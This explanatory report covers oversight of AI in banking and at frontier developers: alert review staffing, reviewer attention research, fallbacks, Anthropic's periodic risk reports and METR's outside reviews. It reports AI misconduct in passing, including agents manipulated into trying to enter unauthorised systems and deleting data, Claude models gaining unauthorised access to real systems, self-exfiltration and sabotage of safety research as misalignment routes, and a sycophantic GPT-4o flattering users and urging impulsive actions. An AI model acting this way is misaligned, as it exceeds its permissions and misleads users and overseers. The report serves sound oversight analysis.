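A reviewer opens the haulage company's file and confirms that the draft overstates the company's debt. The reviewer could correct a single draft and close the alert, but suspects a fault in the system because there are twelve similar alerts, and so reports the problem to the search engineers and the head of business lending. The engineers find that an update in April stopped the search from reading scanned pages. Until they fix the search, officers write the memos for these borrowers by hand.

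The bank then finds 60 earlier memos in the log with the same fault, and sees that it refused four of the borrowers concerned. It tells those four that it relied on outdated accounts and offers them a new decision. The FSB calls such appeals and redress "contestability" and counts them as a form of human oversight. The bank should also tell the vendor if the vendor's software caused the fault, and check whether it must report the incident to an authority.

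Finally, the engineers add scanned accounts to the tests that every new version must pass. They also have the system check that the search can read each document when a borrower uploads it, so the bank would catch the same failure before the model writes a draft. The reviewer records whether each alert was real so that the bank can adjust its thresholds.

### A thousand alerts a day

A large service might produce 1,000 alerts a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes about 83 hours. A person who spends six hours of a shift on reviews can handle 72 alerts, so the service needs 14 reviewers every day, including weekends, which requires about 20 employees. At $70 an hour, the review time costs about $2.1 million a year.

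With only ten reviewers a day, the team would clear 720 alerts and leave 280. After 30 days, the backlog would reach 8,400 alerts, and a new one would wait nearly 12 days. By then, most harm that a quick response could have prevented would have happened.

Reviewing alarms from the bank's memo tool would take far less staff time. The check described earlier would raise about 590 alarms a year, which would take 49 hours to review.

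The large service could raise its alert threshold. Suppose that this halves the number of alerts to 500 a day but misses two of the ten real cases. It saves about 42 hours of review, worth $2,900, so finding each of those two cases would have cost about $1,460. The higher threshold makes sense only if missing a case does less damage than that. A manager who sets the threshold to match what the current team can review lets the staff budget determine how much harm goes undetected. Reviewers should also check a sample of cases just below the threshold, since otherwise nobody will know how many real cases the change misses.

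Reviewers could also clear the queue by spending two minutes on each alert instead of five, but they would probably miss more.

### How well people review

In *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*, Joseph Breeden (2025), who heads an analytics company, calls reliance on human review "one of the great fallacies" in discussions of AI oversight. He bases this on psychological research into how people lose attention, miss rare targets and trust machines too much.

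The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied attention in the 1940s, after Royal Air Force radar operators began missing submarines late in their shifts. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank clock face and pressed a key whenever it jumped twice its usual distance. They missed about 16 per cent of these jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three half-hours.

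People also miss more targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) that volunteers searching cluttered pictures for tools missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when one picture in 100 did. In 2013, Wolfe and colleagues found a similar effect among 125 newly trained US airport screeners. The screeners did better after a practice session in which half the bags contained a threat and they got immediate feedback.

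These results strengthen the case for checking flagged sessions a second time before people see them. In the earlier example, the first check raised about 1,000 alarms, nine of them real. If reviewers missed 30 per cent of the real ones, they would find about six. The second check left about 18 alarms, eight of them real. With nearly half the alarms real, reviewers might miss only 7 per cent and find seven or eight. So people could find more real cases even though the second check loses one. The exact figures may not carry over from pictures to text, but reviewers of text probably also miss fewer real cases when a larger share of the alarms are real.

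Trust in machines causes a different kind of error. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students performed a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had no aid and had to read the instruments themselves.

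*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, tested work closer to a loan officer's. Management consultants used a spreadsheet and interview notes to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in. The researchers designed the task so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. About 84 per cent of the consultants without AI answered correctly, compared with 60 to 70 per cent of those who used GPT-4. The consultants were using the model, not reviewing its finished work, and today's models are much better. But the picture searches suggest that as better models make errors rarer, reviewers will miss a larger share of them.

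The bank's officers caught 80 per cent of the errors that testers planted in a trial. In live use, only 1.2 per cent of drafts contain a serious error, and Wolfe's volunteers missed 30 per cent of their targets when targets were about that rare. The bank can keep planting errors in routine work and promptly tell officers which ones they missed, as long as software removes every planted error before anyone uses the memo to make a lending decision.

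The FSB recommends rewarding staff for the quality of their reviews and investigating those who approve everything. If 1.2 per cent of drafts contain a serious error, the chance that 300 drafts contain none is about 3 per cent. An officer who signs 300 in a row without correcting any has therefore almost certainly missed a serious error.

Joseph Breeden proposes that a second language model screen the output and pass doubtful cases to a person. To reduce the risk that both models share a bias, staff would write specific statements that must be true, and the second model would check those instead of judging whether a message is ethical. For the memos, one statement might be that every breached loan condition in the file appears in the draft. This leaves much less room for interpretation, but the second model could still misread the same table.

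### Should a person approve every decision?

Financial regulators raised similar doubts in 2026, though they were more concerned with speed and volume than with attention. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reported that firms had told British officials in late 2025 that AI agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop. Several wanted more testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes instead. In May, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that Bank of England and FSB executives considered retaining overall accountability more important than keeping a human in the loop.

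In her 30 June speech *Agents of change*, the Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden (2026), said that firms probably can't have a person approve everything an agent does. She argued that existing rules did not anticipate autonomous agents and that more sophisticated governance and accountability may be necessary. Seers (2026) described the speech for Reuters as a potential shift, since the Bank had insisted for years that its existing rules were sufficient.

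An agent that makes thousands of payments an hour can't wait for a person to approve each one. Under the accountability approach, a senior manager would instead set the agent's limits, make sure monitoring works and answer for the results. The FSB accepts that machines may do most of the monitoring in some cases, but says that institutions and individuals remain ultimately accountable.

The banking industry largely agrees. In July, the Global Financial Markets Association, a trade group, asked the FSB not to imply that every use of AI needs human oversight (GFMA, 2026). It considers automated controls and comparisons with other models more sustainable for low-risk uses than manual steps that add no value. Its members would save money on reviewers, but the experiments on attention support its point that manual steps can add little.

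Accountability alone mostly takes effect after the harm. The manager may lose a bonus over a wrongly refused loan, but the borrower needed someone to notice the error before the refusal. The manager may also have to answer for faults that nobody at the bank could see. GFMA itself complains that banks often lack the information and bargaining power to control the risks of a vendor's model, and it wants vendors to share responsibility.

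Few people in this debate want to abolish human review. The head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority called for clear accountability and "the right human oversight", according to the law firm Burges Salmon (2026). According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the FSB's final report, published in October, kept human supervision among its twelve practices, in proportion to a system's risk, complexity and autonomy. In one of the FSB report's case studies, testers at a large life insurer manipulated AI agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files. Strict permissions are a better defence against such actions than a reviewer who reads the log afterwards.

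Human approval is useful when the reviewer has the time and information to catch an error before it does harm. An officer who spends two hours on a memo has both, so the bank should keep requiring the officer's signature. If the bank's agent later sends hundreds of routine e-mails a day, rules and spot checks will catch more errors than a person who clicks "approve" every few seconds. For payments, the FSB suggests human approval above a certain value, so that people focus on the cases where an error would cost most.

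### From one blocked draft to withdrawal

| Action | Example at the bank | Time needed | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one output | Hold back the draft on the haulage company | Seconds | The same fault in other drafts |
| Remove a permission | The agent may write e-mails but not send them | Minutes | Errors in the e-mails it writes |
| Return to an earlier version | Restore the search software from before April | Minutes to days, if somebody kept it | Any faults the old version had |
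| Suspend a use | No AI memos for borrowers with scanned accounts | Minutes to a day | More work for officers |
| Withdraw the model | Officers write every memo by hand | About a day, with a working fallback | Decisions the bank has already made |

The bank should choose the narrowest action that reliably contains the harm. While the cause is unknown, nobody can tell which narrow action is enough, so it is safer to start with a broad one and narrow it later. If the first alerts had come from several kinds of borrower, the bank might have suspended all AI memos for a day and then limited the suspension to memos with scanned accounts.

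Switching off a whole system can also do damage. Members of a British advisory group warned that using a kill switch on a faulty system could block payments across the financial system, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). The FSB therefore includes gradual shutdowns, in which people take over one function at a time.

Returning to an earlier version is hard because the bank must restore the matching instructions and search index as well as the model, and the vendor may no longer offer the old version. In 2012 the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, and returning to earlier software made the losses worse. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight had installed new software correctly on seven of its eight servers, while the eighth ran obsolete code that sent out millions of unintended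 orders. An internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Once trading had begun, engineers removed the new software from the seven working servers, which then began to fail too.

### Stop conditions and a rehearsed fallback

Joseph Breeden expects managers without a fallback to be tempted to keep using a system long after they know it is malfunctioning, because shutting it down is so expensive. He gives no data on how often this happens, but the bank's managers would face the same temptation. Suspending the memo tool for a month would cost nearly $300,000 in officers' time, and the head of business lending would have to explain the delays to customers.

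The bank can remove some of this pressure by setting a stop condition in advance, because the manager on duty then only has to confirm that the condition applies. The bank might suspend a type of memo whenever three drafts in one day contain serious errors with the same cause. The rule should name who can order the suspension, including someone available at night if the system runs then. It should also state what evidence the bank needs before a restart, since managers who lose money every day will tend to accept the first repair that seems to work.

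The bank can estimate in advance how long its fallback would last. Officers write about 200 memos each working day, which takes them 400 hours with the tool. By hand, at three hours each, they could write only 133 in that time, so the queue would grow by 67 a day. With the template that copies figures from the accounts, they could write 160, and the queue would grow by 40. This makes the template the better fallback, even though the bank rejected it for normal use. After two weeks with the template, about 400 memos would be waiting, so the bank should decide in advance which loans come first.

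These figures assume that officers still write as fast as they did before the tool. The bank could test this by switching the tool off in one region for a day every quarter and counting the memos. The practice would also help officers keep their skills. If the fallback is another model, Joseph Breeden recommends always using it for a small share of real work, so that staff know it works.

Some failures are too large for one institution's fallback to handle. Sarah Breeden asks whether key firms should have completely separate backup systems, and whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions during a cyberattack. Ukraine launched such a programme, Power Banking, in 2022. GFMA cautions that banks may find it hard to replace an AI system and wants realistic expectations about exit plans. That is true of many banks, but a bank that can't replace a model should rely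 on it less.

### Models that nobody can recall

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it from every customer at once. It can't withdraw an open-weight model this way, because anyone who has downloaded the parameters can keep and copy them. Taking down the developer's own download page doesn't delete those copies. The developer can publish a repaired version, but each user decides whether to install it.

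Developers cannot centrally monitor open models, because a copy can run on a computer with no internet connection, so its requests, answers and alarms never reach the developer. The developer can ban misuse in the licence, but it has to find out who is breaking the terms before it can enforce them. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. Sarah Breeden notes that people can breach the safeguards of open models, which may be only four to eight months behind the most advanced closed ones.

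A bank that runs an open-weight model therefore has to provide its own logs, filters, alarms and off switch. It also needs a list of every copy it runs, including those inside other vendors' products, and a named person who follows reports of newly discovered faults. But no vendor can change or retire the bank's version, which makes going back to an earlier version much more dependable.

The bank cannot control copies of a model that other people run. If a developer restricts its hosted model because criminals use it to find software weaknesses, the bank should assume that the criminals will have an unrestricted open model of similar ability within months. It should use that time to repair its own systems.

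## What do periodic risk reports add, and who checks them?

A periodic risk report covers everything that has happened since the previous one, while an alarm flags one fault at a time. The report can therefore reveal a problem that shows up slightly in several measures without setting off an alarm in any of them.

Suppose the bank has used its memo tool for six months and its risk team is preparing a quarterly report. The share of drafts with a serious error is still 1.2 per cent. But officers now open the accounts for 55 per cent of memos, down from 90 per cent at launch, and spend an hour and a half on each memo instead of the forecast two hours. They caught 30 of 50 planted errors in the latest round, compared with 40 of 50 in the trial. If they were still catching 80 per cent on average, a result this bad would occur in only about one round in 1,000.

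The engineers saw a steady error rate, and the finance department saw larger savings than it had hoped for. The problem became clear only when the risk team put the figures together. Of the 600 drafts a year with a serious error, officers now miss 40 per cent, or 240. The estimate in the feasibility report was 120 at the same error rate, so the residual risk has doubled even though the model hasn't changed.

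The risk team can also use the report to revisit assumptions that no software monitors, such as whether the bank still employs enough people to write memos by hand, and to check whether the bank has kept its promises. If the bank promised to retest the tool whenever the vendor changed the model, and the log lists three changes but only two tests, the team should tell the committee.

The committee then has to decide whether to renew, restrict or withdraw its approval. The bank can make this decision hard to avoid by letting the approval lapse unless the committee votes to renew it. Otherwise a busy committee may note the report without deciding anything.

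### Anthropic's reporting rules

Anthropic began publishing periodic reports in February 2026 under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes the situation on a coverage date, which can be at most 30 days before publication. It covers every model the public can use on that date. It also covers models that only Anthropic's staff use, if the company has determined that they could pose significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports. The risks that count in that determination are misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend, and automated research, in which AI speeds up science and engineering dangerously.

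Anthropic must also produce an analysis between reports in two cases. The first is the public release of a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is a finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those models, in which case Anthropic has 30 days to publish. In April, for instance, it published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, between its two periodic reports. Because new models are compared with those already analysed, a series of small improvements should eventually require a new analysis too, although Anthropic decides what counts as significant.

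In each report, Anthropic must set out the threats, the evidence about each model, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain why it believes the benefits justify that risk. It must also describe any noteworthy departure from the safeguards in the previous report, explain its decisions since then to use new models internally, and disclose safety goals it missed.

These goals come from a public list with target dates. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met one of them on 6 October, almost three months early. It had built an automated system to search for ways round its biological-weapons classifiers, and compared the results with those of paid outsiders doing the same. The target date for Anthropic's central log of its AI development is 1 January 2027. If the company misses it, it will have to account for the delay within weeks, because it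 must publish its next risk report by mid-February.

Anthropic's own experts write the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report and decide whether to go ahead with the models. Afterwards, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the board.

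The board and the trust must approve a report only when Anthropic's case depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little danger because competitors' models are dangerous anyway. Requiring approval in this case makes sense, because every developer could excuse itself by pointing to the others.

Anthropic may remove material from the public version for legal reasons, to protect trade secrets or privacy, or to keep dangerous information from spreading. It must disclose that each redaction exists. At least 200 employees receive the complete report, so many people could object if the public version were misleading.

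Outside review is compulsory if the trust requests it. Otherwise, it is compulsory only if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the redactions prevent outsiders from judging the company's conclusions. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. It also does so if AI progress reaches, or seems about to reach, twice the fastest pace it sustained without much help from AI, plausibly because of automation. So unless the trust requests a review, whether one is required depends on Anthropic's judgement of its own models.

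### What changed between February and August

The February report covered four kinds of catastrophic risk, mainly for Claude Opus 4.6, which was Anthropic's most capable model at the time. For each, Anthropic described how the harm could happen, what the model could do, which safeguards were in place and how much risk remained. It concluded that the risks were low and that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test".

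Anthropic published the second report, 186 pages long, on 14 August. Its coverage date was 15 July, the earliest the policy allowed.

| Risk | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings (called sabotage in February) | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence |
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | February's rating corrected to low |
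| New kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | No reported change |

The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the rating for automated research is unchanged at "low", but the February table put it at "very low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure of this rating than before because its most concrete tests were saturated.

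For misalignment, Anthropic built a more formal argument than in February. It divided the risk into misalignment that it knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model in most situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular situations. The risk from each is

probability that it exists × harm if it exists × share of the harm that safeguards don't stop

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1 per cent chance of unknown misalignment in most situations, that it would lead to a catastrophe 5 per cent of the time without safeguards, and that safeguards would prevent 60 per cent of those catastrophes. The risk of catastrophe is then 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.4, or 1 in 5,000.

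Anthropic considers this kind of misalignment very unlikely. Its evidence comes from experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It also thinks safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent the harm. The blogger thezvi (2026) disputes this last estimate in *Anthropic Risk Report*, because misalignment that got past every test would probably get past the monitoring too. If safeguards prevented only 10 per cent of the catastrophes in the example, the risk would rise to about 1 in 2,200. The objection seems right, since the estimate for safeguards should assume that the tests have already failed.

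The report also lists eight ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe, such as a model copying itself out of the company or secretly weakening safety research. thezvi doubts that anyone can learn much about dangers that aren't on the list by dealing with these eight.

Anthropic thought its reasoning would "likely still support" a rating of "very low", as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports, but it raised the rating to "low" because of uncertainty after incidents in security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Raising the rating was reasonable, because a surprising failure is evidence about the people who assess the risk as well as about the model, and should make them less confident in their other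 estimates.

Anthropic had disclosed those incidents on 30 July, two weeks after the coverage date. Its policy allows a report to include later events but doesn't commit Anthropic to covering all of them. If the report had excluded everything after the coverage date, Anthropic could have published a rating of "very low" two weeks after announcing that its models had broken into other organisations' systems.

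The correction to February's rating for known weapons followed the discovery that classifiers had not run on some contractors' conversations. Anthropic admitted that it had not considered that part of its operations a source of risk, and concluded that other similar problems were now more likely to exist. Corrections like this are one of the best reasons to publish on a schedule, because the company has to reread its previous report.

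The two reports are only partly comparable. The February table rates risks in words, without probabilities, so readers can see that the misalignment risk rose but not by how much. Anthropic also changed two of its thresholds between the reports. The threshold for new kinds of weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may already provide significant help, but finds that they don't meet the new definition.

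The other change concerned automated research. If AI tools doubled the speed of research but other obstacles slowed it by the same amount, overall progress would continue at its old pace. Under the July wording, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed in that case, because it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration. Both changes can be defended, but thezvi expects developers to adjust a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and argues that they should need much stronger reasons to do so.

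The August report also disclosed a model that nobody outside Anthropic could use. The company calls it Model 2 and considers it somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Employees use it heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The Next Web adds that the model had not gone through all the tests Anthropic runs before a release.

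### What other developers publish

OpenAI and Google DeepMind report mainly on one model at a time, OpenAI in system cards and Google DeepMind in model cards. For Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Google DeepMind also published a separate report on tests under its Frontier Safety Framework. Customers get these documents when they are deciding whether to use a model. But a company needn't explain in a release report what happened to its earlier promises, and it may never write one for a model it uses only internally.

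In August, The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's disclosures about its safeguards. The six-monthly reports under the EU's code are confidential. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research organisation GovAI hopes that other companies will copy Anthropic's reports. It also fears that some will use the rest of the policy, which relaxed several of Anthropic's earlier commitments, as an excuse to weaken their own.

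A developer that reports less will usually look safer. Readers of two system cards and a 186-page document admitting errors may conclude that Anthropic has the most problems, when it may only have disclosed the most. Common reporting rules would remove this disadvantage of being open.

### How quickly a report goes out of date

METR reported in November 2026 that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. It measures a task by the time a skilled person would need, and counts the length at which a model succeeds half the time. After t months, the length has grown by a factor of

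2^(t / 3.6)

Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about 3.2-fold in six months. But the evidence in a report can already be a month old when the report appears, so it may be seven months old just before the next one.

| Age of the evidence | When this happens | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | On publication day | 1.2-fold |
| 4 months | Just before the next report, if they appear every three months | 2.2-fold |
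| 7 months | Just before the next report, if they appear every six months | 3.8-fold |

If the best model could complete ten-hour tasks on the coverage date, its successors might manage 38-hour tasks, nearly a week's work, seven months later.

Risk doesn't necessarily grow at the same rate. Longer tasks may make some dangers much worse and leave others almost unchanged, and safeguards also improve. A report on a particular model stays fairly accurate if the model and its uses stay the same, but the description of the company as a whole, including its newest models and the work it gives them, goes out of date. The extra analyses between reports are meant to cover these changes, which they can do only if Anthropic correctly judges when one is necessary.

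The obvious remedy, reporting more often, can lead to worse tests, as Anthropic found with a shorter interval. Its first policy, from 2023, required tests every three months. A year later, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round three days late and that the delay had made the tests better. Some of the tests had also left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation", having found that teams were putting frequent tests ahead of thorough ones.

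This account comes from one company, which has just missed a deadline and so has an interest in longer ones. But an outside evaluator ran into a similar problem. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to quickly establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model did too well on them, and METR would have needed to develop more hard tasks to find the limit. It had to rely instead on past trends and some information from Anthropic.

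A better solution is to update different parts of the report on different schedules. Every month, a developer could publish a page that lists the models in use, any new incidents, the results of a few fixed tests, and whether each risk rating still holds. Thorough tests and a full reassessment could follow every six months, or sooner after a large change. The monthly page would take little time because it needs no new methods. The developer would also have to confirm ratings that it might otherwise leave in place without much thought.

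The bank needs a different timetable because its tool changes mainly when the vendor replaces the model or officers change how they use it. One unannounced update matters more to the bank than seven months of progress elsewhere. A quarterly report is probably frequent enough if each new version also triggers a retest.

### METR's reviews

METR, the nonprofit whose measurements of task length appear above, has reviewed Anthropic's reports more regularly than any other outside reviewer. Its level of access has varied widely.

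The first review covered a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which Anthropic rated "very low but not negligible". For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions. Anthropic (2025) also asked METR and an internal team whether the redactions were appropriate. A reviewer needs to see both drafts to judge what the public version leaves out.

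In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again in its unredacted form. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) finds that Anthropic generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. METR first assessed the version of 11 February, then a revised version it received on 3 March. METR (2026) published both reviews and expected Anthropic to update the public report in line with the revised version.

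The May review was harsher. It dealt with February's claim that the risk from automated research was very low, which rested partly on a survey of employees who used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey was poorly framed, its sample was too small and its answer options were too coarse. METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to questions like these. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

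The missing answer probably weakened the survey less than the small sample did. If ten researchers all answered "no" when asked whether the model could replace them, then by the usual 95 per cent standard, up to 26 per cent of all researchers could still disagree. With nine answers, the limit rises only to 28 per cent. The miscount matters more as a warning sign, because it favoured the company's conclusion and nobody inside the company had caught it.

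METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could create danger by greatly speeding up research, even without automating all of it. In August, Anthropic addressed this and estimated that AI had made the company's research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the lack of any reports, in the months since the model's release, that it had automated a key field. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. The bank's test of 500 memos was similarly encouraging but too small.

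Anthropic planned changes to the report in response to METR's first review, and METR wrote a second review that accounted for them. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) still concludes that the report doesn't adequately support its claim. METR recommends reading the original review, which is a useful precaution because a company that corrects its report before the criticism appears can make the reviewer look mistaken or petty. Publishing both reviews also lets readers see what the first one changed.

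The reviews of the August report came in two parts. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers the section on misalignment. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it, but did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

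For automated research, METR had much deeper access, including extensive data that Anthropic doesn't publish. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use on 15 July was low. But METR considers it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This is a more serious disagreement than the one in May, since it affects which safeguards the company should have.

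Outsiders can't easily settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on the same day, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions, and it lists which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warns that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's interpretation of that evidence, where a second opinion would be most valuable.

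The calculation above also applies to reviews. METR's May review of Opus 4.6 appeared a month after Anthropic had announced the far more capable Mythos Preview. METR's review of 5 November came 113 days after the August report's coverage date, long enough for the length of task AI can complete to double. Reviews this late can improve the next report, but they can do little to influence decisions about the models they cover. Anthropic's policy asks reviewers in a full external review to comment within 30 days, and the company hopes eventually to have their verdict before its board and trust consider a report.

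### One review of four companies

METR has also tried a format that no single developer controls. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March and examined the risk of a rogue deployment, in which agents operate inside a company without people's knowledge or permission.

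When each company writes its own report, it chooses the categories, the definition of "low" and the date. A common assessment covers the same risk at every company in the same period, so a weakness that all four share is easier to recognise as an industry problem. METR also states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

The pilot covered only one kind of risk. It was also voluntary, so a developer could avoid comparison by not taking part. A company that expects the worst results has the strongest reason to decline the next invitation, unless customers or regulators begin to ask why it is missing.

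### Do companies mark their own work?

Companies mostly check their own risk reports. At Anthropic, staff choose the tests, run them, interpret the results and write the report, and the chief executive approves it. GovAI considers the reports valuable for transparency but points out that they still rely largely on the company's self-reporting.

The August report shows that this process can produce unwelcome news. Anthropic rated two risks higher than in February, corrected an old rating and disclosed failures that outsiders were unlikely to discover. thezvi was sceptical of the reports at first, but came to value them for revealing alarming information that the company didn't have to disclose. Anthropic also published criticism by its own model, Mythos 5. It gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the misalignment section misrepresented or left out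 anything important. After 24 minutes, the model called the section candid overall, but found part of it "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected to the complete redaction of one informative incident.

The Next Web reports that Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair and wrote that the first ones would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time. It published anyway, which suggests that deadlines can harm reports as well as tests. A model can easily review every draft. But this model was assessing a judgement about its own trustworthiness, as it wrote itself, so its review can't replace an independent one.

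Self-reporting works best when the company wants to know the answer and bad news would do it little harm, and is least reliable when an honest rating would delay a product worth billions. The two reports so far don't show how Anthropic would behave in the second case, because it rated every risk low enough to continue.

The trust could have provided a check. Since April 2026 it has had the power to request an outside review of any risk report, and it must approve the reviewers, but it had not requested one by the time the August report came out. METR reviewed parts of that report, but under arrangements with Anthropic's management. thezvi thinks the trust should at least request a review of the next report. Doing so would have few downsides and would establish the practice before a dispute makes it awkward.

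Under a separate provision, an outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. The check could reveal a late report or a missing approval. It doesn't cover whether the risk ratings are right, so a company could pass with a report that was on time but badly wrong.

### What makes a reviewer independent

Under Anthropic's policy, neither the organisation carrying out a full external review nor its reviewers and their superiors may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. The reviewer's income and reputation must not "depend entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies.

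These rules still allow friends to review each other's work, and they allow a firm to earn 80 per cent of its income from AI developers, because it would not depend on them entirely. A firm that could lose its largest client over a harsh verdict may resolve doubtful points in that client's favour without noticing. Auditors of company accounts have long had the same problem, because the companies they examine pay them. It would be safer for several developers to pay into a common fund and for a regulator or another outside body to choose the reviewer, because no developer could then punish a critic by taking its money elsewhere.

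Reviewers' access to information matters as much as payment. A reviewer who sees only the finished report can spot weak arguments but can't discover facts the report leaves out. In February, for example, careful readers could have questioned the survey, but they could not have discovered the contractors' conversations, which Anthropic itself had overlooked.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would get access similar to that of employees. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that the team's six members can use nearly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors, and that they work on company hardware and have space in its offices. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis, though the November assessment shows how much it can still redact. Anthropic is also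 working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. The company had also pledged in the White House accord to use outside evaluators.

The harshest objection to this arrangement comes from Gyges (2026), whose *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* argues that METR is not one. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges believes METR would probably have to withdraw if the rules for accountants applied. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

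Gyges is right about the comparison with banks. A bank supervisor's powers come from the law, so a bank can't dismiss its examiners over a critical report. METR can't demand a document, delay a release or fine anyone. Its influence comes from what it publishes, and Anthropic could end the arrangement. The embarrassment of doing so offers some protection, but only while people are paying attention.

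METR is at least some check on Anthropic. In May it published a finding that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and in November it disputed the company's view of a threshold. A reviewer that only wanted to please Anthropic would have done neither. But both times METR accepted the overall conclusion that the risk was low. That may be because the risk really was low, or because METR is willing to criticise details but reluctant to challenge a major decision. It will be hard to tell which until Anthropic calls a risk acceptable and METR has reason to disagree.

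A second reviewer could help before then. If an organisation without social ties to AI developers received the same confidential evidence as METR and reached its own conclusion before seeing METR's, agreement between the two would be stronger evidence. A second review would cost more, and few organisations have the skills to do one. The field is small, and the people who understand these models best have usually worked with the people who build them, which is a reason to train reviewers elsewhere, including in government. Until those reviewers exist, METR's access is much better than none, and the bank should read its reviews alongside any report a developer publishes about itself.

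## Which stage caught recent failures?

Developers have published unusually detailed accounts of five failures between April 2025 and October 2026. Tests stopped one model before its release. The other four failures got past the early stages, and the longest lasted eleven months.

### An update that users liked

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and it reached all users the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

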